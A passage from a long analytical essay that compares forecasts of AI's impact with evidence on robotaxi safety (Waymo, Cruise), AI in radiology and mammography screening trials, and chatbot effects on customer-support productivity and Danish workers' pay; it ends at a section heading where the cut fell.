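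*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from a different formula. It also doesn't matter much for a 20% improvement, since a fleet that had driven 11 billion miles would have seen about 99 deaths. It matters for cars that are much safer than human drivers, because the evidence would be a handful of deaths.

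Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. They recommended simulation, pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence came in. In practice, most of the miles have come from paid service. In an update on its first 170 million driverless miles, Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. RAND's hypothetical fleet would take more than nine weeks to cover that distance.

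### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was Waymo's main rival. GM said in 2017 that it would run a commercial service in dense cities by 2019. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and in August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides across the city at any hour.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit the pedestrian too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the right response to a collision, but it was wrong here because a person was under the car, a situation that even millions of test miles might never include.

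Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department also said Cruise had not at first shown its officials the part of the video with the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

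The crash and the company's handling of it both contributed to the end of the service, so the case doesn't show that a single accident must end one. But a good average safety record would not have shown whether the cars would drag someone again, and outsiders couldn't check the average. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles in 2021–2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate because only Waymo published its mileage.

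Waymo kept its permits, and its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

### What expansion takes besides driving

Waymo's cars drive only on roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so it has to map roads in each new city before its cars can drive there.

The cars also need human help. Waymo says that in unusual situations a car can ask a remote worker for information about its surroundings. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in the company's California filings for the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 per 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. The rate per mile had not changed since the previous quarter, so the number of stops grew as fast as the mileage.

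Running a fleet also involves charging, cleaning and repairing the cars and sending them where riders will want them. In the same quarter, 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been preparing new territory or recovering from a pause of more than two months in freeway service.

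Developing and running self-driving cars is expensive. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Those figures include the division's other businesses, but Waymo itself raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

Permits limit where self-driving services can operate. In August 2026, California's Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion of Waymo's permitted area to 18 counties, up from five in the company's previous filing. Waymo said it would roll out the service gradually.

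Insurers have to price the risk in a new city before the cars have any record there, and a good record in dry, flat Phoenix may be of little use for estimating the risk in a city with steep streets or snow. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) deals with this problem.

### The service in late 2026

According to Hong, Waymo operated in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 and listed 15 more as next. Earlier that month, it had opened the service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes further growth in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Nashville, Orlando and San Diego within one week.

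Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet sizes. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg estimates from September that add up to more than 3,600 cars, including over 1,200 in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix. The estimates for several newer cities are 100 or fewer.

The company's latest nationwide figure, from February, is more than 400,000 rides a week. It is out of date, because Hubbard puts California alone at about 357,000 a week in September, up 50% from a year earlier. That is roughly 170 rides a week for each car in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total would be around 600,000 a week, though cars in newer cities may well be less busy.

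Waymo's service is a real business, but at 4 million miles a week it would still account for less than 0.01% of the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

### Are the cars safer than people?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas. The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

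On this comparison, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77 for human drivers. It had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the 95% figure is uncertain, but the true reduction is unlikely to be less than about 85%.

The human figure for injuries is adjusted upward because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo's cars are often empty, so some of the reduction may come from having nobody aboard to injure. However, crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell, by 82%, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and its human drivers include drunk and tired ones, so it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than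 a careful, sober driver.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that took this into account. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury than human drivers of recent models.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did the most independent comparison. Its researchers took crash reports that several companies had filed with the federal road safety agency between 2021 and 2024, and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06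 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

That is a reduction of 68%. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and the crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. The researchers had to rely on mileage data from Waymo and on their own judgment of which crashes to count.

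The results have also held up as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles.

None of this settles the question about deaths, and Waymo itself says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison. Its mileage has passed RAND's 275 million, since California alone added 33.3 million miles between July and September, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. That death counts even though the Waymo did not cause the crash, because the human death rate also includes crashes that somebody else caused.

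### Slow adoption or missing reliability

One reading of this history is that the cars could drive by about 2010, but regulation, liability and public caution delayed their use. The other is that they could drive most of the time, but were not yet capable of driving reliably enough for regular service.

Google's reports support the second reading, at least for the early years. Google told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that its test drivers had taken control 341 times in about 424,000 miles between September 2014 and November 2015. It replayed the riskier cases in simulation and found that the car would have hit something in 13 of them, or about once every 33,000 miles. Even after allowing for unreported crashes, Kalra and Paddock estimated that human drivers crash about once every 260,000 miles. The comparison is crude because some of the 13 might have been minor bumps, but it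 suggests that the cars needed more than regulatory approval before they were ready for service.

Slow adoption also does not easily explain what happened in Arizona. The state welcomed self-driving tests from 2015 and explicitly allowed cars without a driver in 2018. Yet when Waymo launched its paid service there in December 2018, it generally kept an employee at the wheel. Removing that employee would have saved wages, so Waymo probably did not yet trust the cars enough. Riders were not the obstacle either, given how quickly they took up the service later.

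Since 2020 the first reading has become more plausible. Where they operate, the cars now crash less often than human drivers, and much of the remaining delay comes from permits, depots and money. But some of the extra work makes up for things the cars still can't do. A human driver would not seem fully competent if they needed every street mapped in advance and remote help every 200 miles. IIHS notes that no existing car can drive itself in all conditions.

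Narayanan and Kapoor's point about learning from real roads partly reconciles the two readings. The cars weren't reliable enough, and developers could fix that only slowly because mistakes during learning could kill people. A better learning method could have shortened the wait, but developers would still have needed evidence from real roads.

A decade of missed dates was poor evidence for critics' claim that driverless service would never arrive. Demonstrations were good evidence that the task was possible, but they were a poor guide for forecasting when a business could stop paying someone to supervise the cars. Data on how often the cars failed would have been a better guide, since the 2015 reports showed how much the cars still had to improve.

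Growth remained hard to predict even after the service worked. eWeek suggested that if ridership kept growing as it had between 2023 and 2025, Waymo could reach a million rides a week by early 2026, but in February 2026 Waymo reported just over 400,000.

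## Radiology: accurate image readers and the radiologist's job

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are doctors who specialise in reading medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do this better within five years, or ten at most, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Deep learning had already done very well at recognising images, which seemed to be most of what radiologists did.

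Hinton revised the forecast in May 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he admitted he had spoken too broadly, and said that he had meant only image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

### The record since 2016

The products arrived quickly. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, about three-quarters of all medical AI devices, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The FDA authorised another 86 AI devices across all fields of medicine in the second quarter of 2026, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*.

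Demand for radiologists rose anyway. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, and Mousa reports that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years, though this figure doesn't measure demand for them.

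Mousa puts radiologists' average pay at $520,000 in 2025, about 48% more than in 2015. US consumer prices rose by roughly 35% over the same decade, so real pay rose by only about 10%. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a higher 2025 average of $571,000. On either figure, pay did not fall, as it would have if hospitals had needed fewer radiologists.

### Test images and hospital images

Radiology looked easy to automate because its inputs are digital and many of its questions have yes-or-no answers. CheXNet, a model from 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists and could classify a scan in under a second on a single consumer graphics chip. But a model's test accuracy often fell when it moved to a new hospital.

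The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system is used on and those it learned from. Hospitals use different scanners and settings, treat different patients and record their data differently. A model may also learn from image features unrelated to disease. Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Yet of the 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

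Test set designers also often exclude hard cases, such as blurred images and patients whose diagnosis is ambiguous. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding, because both show up as bright streaks.

Distribution shift is still a problem for new products. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on a Google system for reading mammograms (breast X-rays). On 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the system caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms. When the researchers ran it on live data at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, its scores had shifted enough that they needed to reset the threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious. Hospitals can correct such a shift, but they have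 to check for it first.

Radiologists' scores in these comparisons can mislead too. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review of 16 studies of AI in breast imaging. AI beat radiologists who were reading prepared sets of images for research, but did only about as well as radiologists had done in their original readings of ordinary screening patients. One possible reason is that doctors read test images differently from those they see in ordinary practice. Mousa cites a study of 27 mammogram readers that found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a test set and their accuracy with live patients. If that holds generally, benchmarks on which AI beats radiologists overstate its advantage in practice, even if the AI performs as well there as it did on the test.

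### One finding at a time

Most radiology models do a single task on one type of image, such as detecting lung nodules on a chest CT scan. A radiologist looking at the same scan also has to notice problems nobody asked about, such as a broken rib or an enlarged heart. Covering even a modest part of a radiologist's day would take dozens of models. About 60% of existing models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but these conditions account for only a minority of US imaging.

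This limit on capability has been loosening. In February 2026, Qure.ai received FDA clearance for software that marks findings across six regions of a chest X-ray, including bones and the heart, according to AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software*. Newer systems draft a report on the whole image.

### Who is responsible for the reading

Even a model that could read every image would face stricter rules if it worked without a radiologist. The FDA requires makers of assistive software to show that it matches tools already on the market. Makers of autonomous software must also show that it will refuse images it can't handle, such as blurred ones or those from an unfamiliar scanner.

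IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, is one of the few products to have met the higher standard. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with this damage, requires two photographs that meet a minimum resolution, and refers the patient to a specialist if the image quality is poor.

Malpractice insurers are another obstacle because they worry that one faulty program could injure many patients at once. Mousa reports that standard contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. The maker of IDx-DR addressed this by promising to pay for damages itself if a clinic follows the instructions. Liability remains unsettled even when a doctor is involved. Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one.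 Britain's NHS has begun to receive negligence claims that name AI as a possible factor.

Payment rules can also speed adoption. In 2001 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used computer-aided detection, early software that marked suspicious areas. By 2010 radiologists used it on about 74% of US mammograms. Early trials had been encouraging, but a study of 43 clinics found that the seven that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and did not find more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. Like Watson for Oncology, the software spread before anyone had shown that it helped, so wide use of a medical AI product is poor evidence that it works.

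### Automating a task and automating a job

Reading images is one of many tasks in a radiologist's job. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, and teaching. The study is old, and the share must be much higher for radiologists who work remotely and read scans all day, so their jobs are more exposed to AI.

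Cheaper reading can also increase the number of scans. Suppose AI took over all image reading at the three hospitals and radiologists' other work grew in proportion to the number of scans. Each scan would then take 64% as much of a radiologist's time as before, so the hospitals would need as many radiologists as before if the number of scans rose by 56% (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56).

Growth on that scale has happened before. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images. Vancouver General Hospital found that its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. The typical time to report an emergency patient's X-ray fell from 76 hours to 38 after departments went digital. From 2000 to 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%, and Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs. However, scanners were also getting faster in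 those years, so digital reading doesn't explain the whole increase.

Cheaper reading will not affect demand in the same way everywhere. A screening programme invites people by age, so cheaper reading doesn't increase the number of invitations. The extra work there comes from policy on whom to invite. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that new guidelines also recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies, in programmes already short of radiologists.

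### What radiologists do with an AI's prediction

If AI cannot replace radiologists yet, it could still assist them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They hired 227 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely and had them judge past patients' chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

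The AI had learned from about 250,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each abnormality. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every answer with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning that 85% of the time it would score a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Optimally combining its predictions with the radiologists' judgments would have raised the AUC to 0.88.

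Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although it moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Accuracy improved when the AI confidently predicted that nothing was wrong and fell when its predictions were uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

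Accurate extra information should not hurt someone who uses it properly, so Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists had changed their minds:

log(final odds) = b × log(LR) + d × log(initial odds)

The initial odds are the radiologist's odds before seeing the AI's prediction. LR is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that prediction is if the patient has the condition than if not. Someone who updates correctly has b = d = 1 and calculates LR after allowing for what they already know. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. In the best-fitting model, they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same X-ray.

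Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4 when taken on its own. If the prediction were independent evidence, the correct answer would be 50%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would get to only about 30%. If the AI was instead responding to the same faint shadow that the radiologist had already taken into account, its prediction adds nothing and the correct answer is still 20%. The same radiologist's answer is then too high, even though it gives the AI less weight than independent evidence would deserve.

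Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. This challenges the usual arrangement, in which AI assists and a doctor decides. But the radiologists had seen only fifty worked examples of the AI's output before they began, and people who use a tool every day may learn when to trust it. The study also measured accuracy by agreement with specialists, not by patient outcomes.

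In other experiments, radiologists trusted AI too much. Sánchez describes one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The organisers had made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, a much higher rate than in real products, so the effect may differ in size in hospitals. The two findings are compatible, because a person who can't tell good advice from bad may ignore some good advice and follow some bad advice.

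In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied the ordinary use of software that detects blood clots in the lungs. They followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at a large academic health system that had introduced the software. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or started deferring to it.

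The number of scans rose by 16%, while the average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours and death rates hardly changed. Each radiologist went from reading an average of 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take as a sign of higher productivity. This is weak evidence, because ten scans are a very small part of a month's work. The main change was probably that fewer radiologists were reading this type of scan, since the total rose by only 16% while the number per radiologist nearly doubled.

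AI assistance does not reliably save time either. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI's predictions slowed radiologists by about 4%. Curtis Langlotz, a former president of the Radiological Society of North America, said in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check everything it marks.

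### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence for using AI in radiology comes from a randomised trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas for them.

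| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that in the AI group, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant increase in false alarms.

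The remaining worry was that the AI might be missing dangerous tumours. These would appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. In the follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

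That is a 12% reduction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial established that AI support was not unacceptably worse by this measure, but not that it prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presented the 12% as a real reduction.

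Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a significant increase (p = 0.031). But the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably not have been found within two years otherwise. Many may be dangerous tumours that radiologists caught early, which is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those does a woman no good, but finding either kind raises sensitivity. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, which is encouraging, but Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

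The workload result is the more secure of the two, but nearly all the savings came from dropping the second reading that is standard in Sweden. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop. A 44% cut in readings does not mean that a clinic needs 44% fewer radiologists, because they also examine the women who are called back, and slightly more women were called back in the AI group. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial also used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were fairly experienced.

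Some clinics already use AI to reduce the number of mammograms read by two radiologists. The Capital Region of Denmark has used it since November 2021 to decide whether a mammogram gets one reader or two. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* gives the saving in its title. A hospital in Stockholm replaced one of the two readers with AI after a study of 55,581 women. According to Healthcare in Europe, two radiologists found 250 cancers in that study, one radiologist with AI found 261, and AI alone found 246.

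### Reading without a radiologist

The last of those figures suggests that some screening could be done without radiologists. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulators allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Katz was thinking partly of cost, because rising demand for scans has made radiologists more expensive.

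AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that Jack Brunner, head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful. The Doctors Council (2026), a union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, also objected. Both have an interest in the outcome, as does Katz, a hospital executive with a large wage bill.

David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network and spoke on the same panel, later made a narrower claim. According to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, he said AI is right 99.97% of the time in low-risk patients with an essentially negative scan. Accuracy can be high even when a program misses cancers, because most screening scans are normal. In the Swedish trial, fewer than 1% of women had a cancer that doctors found at screening or in the next two years, so a program that called every mammogram normal would have been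 right more than 99% of the time. To judge whether AI can safely clear scans alone, a hospital would need to know how many cancers the AI misses.

The European Union cleared a product that reads chest X-rays without a radiologist in 2022, according to *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. In the United States, the main development of 2026 has been software that drafts the radiologist's report. The FDA gave Cognita's chest X-ray model a "breakthrough" designation in March, and *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reports two more in June. The designation speeds up the FDA's review of a product but does not authorise its sale.

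These systems examine the whole image, so they could solve the problem of narrow products. They don't change the legal arrangement, because a radiologist still reviews the draft. The early gains are also modest. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports an 18% improvement in efficiency from preliminary data on Cognita's model. If all image reading sped up by that much, a radiologist who spends 36% of the day on it would save about 6% of their working time.

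### A wrong forecast or an early one

Hinton forecast how well AI would read images and based a recommendation about the radiologist's job on that forecast. The forecast has turned out partly right. On some well-defined questions, AI now reads images as well as most radiologists or better, and in Sweden it has taken over a large share of the second readings. But the forecast's ten years have passed, and AI does not yet match radiologists across everything they look at.

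The recommendation was wrong. A US radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so if programmes had stopped taking trainees after 2016, hospitals that already have record vacancies would be missing several thousand more radiologists. Even if the forecast about image reading had been correct, it would not have justified stopping training, because it left out the rest of the job, the liability rules and the growth in scans.

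The forecast for the whole job might still come true later, depending on how firm these obstacles are. Mousa argues that better models alone can't remove many of them, such as malpractice risk and the need to talk to patients. That seems right for now, but liability rules can change with evidence, as they did when the maker of IDx-DR agreed to cover its own errors. Radiologists' work looks most exposed to automation in screening mammography, because the task is well defined, most scans are normal, and trials can count the missed cancers.

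Hinton's defenders would have a better case if training places and vacancies began to fall while the number of scans kept rising. The figures up to 2025 show the opposite. But they mostly reflect a decade of software that checked scans for one thing at a time, so they are weaker evidence of what will happen as hospitals adopt systems that can draft a whole report.

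## Chatbots at work: a call-centre trial and Danish payroll records

Most radiology software does one task in one profession, whereas chatbots built on language models can help with parts of many office jobs. One study found that AI suggestions raised the number of problems a company's customer support staff solved per hour by 15%. Another found that Danish workers who used chatbots had seen no measurable change in pay or hours two years after ChatGPT came out. Both results can be right, because the first study measured the output of staff who spent nearly all day on the task the tool was made for, while the second measured the pay and hours of people who used chatbots for a small part of the week.

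### AI suggestions in customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 people who answered technical questions by text chat for a large software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small American businesses with problems such as payroll or account access. The average chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong.

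The AI tool read the conversation and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. Its developer built it on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, and trained it further on the company's past chats. The training gave more weight to chats by the best performers, so the tool was partly a way to pass their habits on to other workers.

The company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. It had a limited budget and only two trainers, so people on the same team got access at different times, and 1,636 had it at some point during the study. This staggered start let the researchers compare workers who already had the tool with similar workers who were still waiting. Leaving out the error term, their model was

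y = α + δ + γX + βA

Here y is the number of chats a worker resolves per hour in a given month. α is that worker's usual level, δ is anything that affects everyone that month, such as tax season, and X is the worker's experience in months. A is 1 if the worker has the tool and 0 if not, so β is the effect of the tool.

These adjustments matter because the company tended to give the tool to stronger workers, who were already resolving 2.0 chats an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. Adjusting only for month and location gives a gain of 24%. Comparing workers with their own earlier record and allowing for experience reduces the estimate to 0.30 chats an hour, or 15%. Workers finished each chat 8.5% faster and handled more chats at once. On average, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction did not change significantly.

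Managers chose who got access, so this was not a randomised trial. The company had run a small randomised pilot in August 2020 with about 50 workers, but the researchers had no record of who was in its control group. They compared the pilot's users with everyone else who lacked the tool and got similar results. They also estimated the effect using the date when a worker's team first got access, which depends less on managers' opinions of individuals. That raised the estimated gain to 0.55 chats an hour, so favouritism towards strong workers probably doesn't explain it.

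The least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more chats an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New staff gained far more than those with over a year's experience, and workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. Some of the improvement was real learning, because people who had used the software for a few months still finished chats faster when it broke down than they had before they got it. Breakdowns were rare, though, and the estimates are rough.

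*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, splits the staff into five groups. AI use cut response times by 12–13% in two groups but raised them by 9% in another, whose customers were also more likely to come back within ten minutes. An average improvement can therefore hide worse results for some staff.

Exam scores would have been a poor guide to the 15% gain. GPT-3.5, a later model than the one behind the tool, scored near the bottom on the bar exam. The tool was still useful because its task was narrow, its developer had plenty of past chats to train it on, and workers filtered out bad suggestions. They followed only 38% of all suggestions on average.

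Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or how many people the company hired. A company whose staff solve 15% more problems an hour could serve more customers, employ fewer people or raise wages, and the study doesn't show which of these happened.

### Danish surveys and payroll records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked directly at pay and employment. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 Danish workers to answer a survey about chatbots, and about 25,000 workers from 7,000 workplaces responded. The sample covered 11 occupations in which chatbots could plausibly save time, including software developers, marketers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly payroll records up to December 2024, so the researchers could compare what workers said with what employers paid them.

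Chatbots had spread quickly. Among workers whose employer encouraged chatbot use, supplied a chatbot and trained staff, 93% had tried one at work, compared with 41% of those whose employer did none of this. Daily use was much rarer, at 28% and 7% respectively.

Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working hours on average. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated this from how often workers used a chatbot and how much time they said they saved on days they used one. Someone who reported saving 15–60 minutes counted as saving 37.5 minutes. If they used the chatbot once a week, that came to 7.5 minutes per working day, or 1.6% of an eight-hour day. Someone who used it daily and reported saving more than an hour counted as saving 90 minutes, or 19%. The average ranged from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketers.

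Workers may misjudge how much time they save, as the programmers in the 2025 trial did. The payroll records don't have this problem, but a simple comparison of users' and non-users' pay would still mislead. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, and other users earned about 4% more. Both gaps already existed before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The researchers therefore compared changes in pay:

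effect = (change in users' pay) − (change in non-users' pay)

The estimated average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the 95% confidence intervals rule out effects larger than 2% in either direction. The researchers also found no significant effect in any single occupation, though those estimates are less precise. Nor did they find one among daily users or people who reported saving more than an hour on days when they used a chatbot.

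The workers' own impressions agree with the records. Among users, 97.7% said chatbots had not affected their earnings. Users reported an average effect of 0.19% where employers encouraged chatbots and 0.05% elsewhere. The 2025 version of the paper estimated that workers received only 3–7% of their productivity gains as higher pay.

Rigid pay scales don't seem to be the main reason earnings didn't change. Danish teachers' pay depends mostly on national agreements, while software developers negotiate their own, yet neither group's earnings changed. Employers may have kept the gains, workers may have used them to make their jobs easier, or the gains may be smaller than workers think.

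The study is weaker evidence about productivity than about pay. If users really save 3% of their time and employers pass on a third of that gain as pay, earnings would rise by 1%, which the study could not distinguish from zero. The researchers also had no data on firms' revenue after 2022, so the study doesn't show that chatbots failed to raise output. It is better evidence against large job losses by the end of 2024, because total employment in workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not changed by more than 2% relative to other workplaces.

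Comparing users with non-users also can't detect an effect that is the same for both, as would happen if employers everywhere had stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work. Humlum and Vestergaard consider this unlikely, because the 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark stayed steady at about 20%, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

However, chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's launch. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed Danes. But people often change jobs to get a raise, and the comparison group includes everyone who stayed in the same occupation, so chatbots may explain only a little of that difference.

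### How a 40% saving becomes 1%

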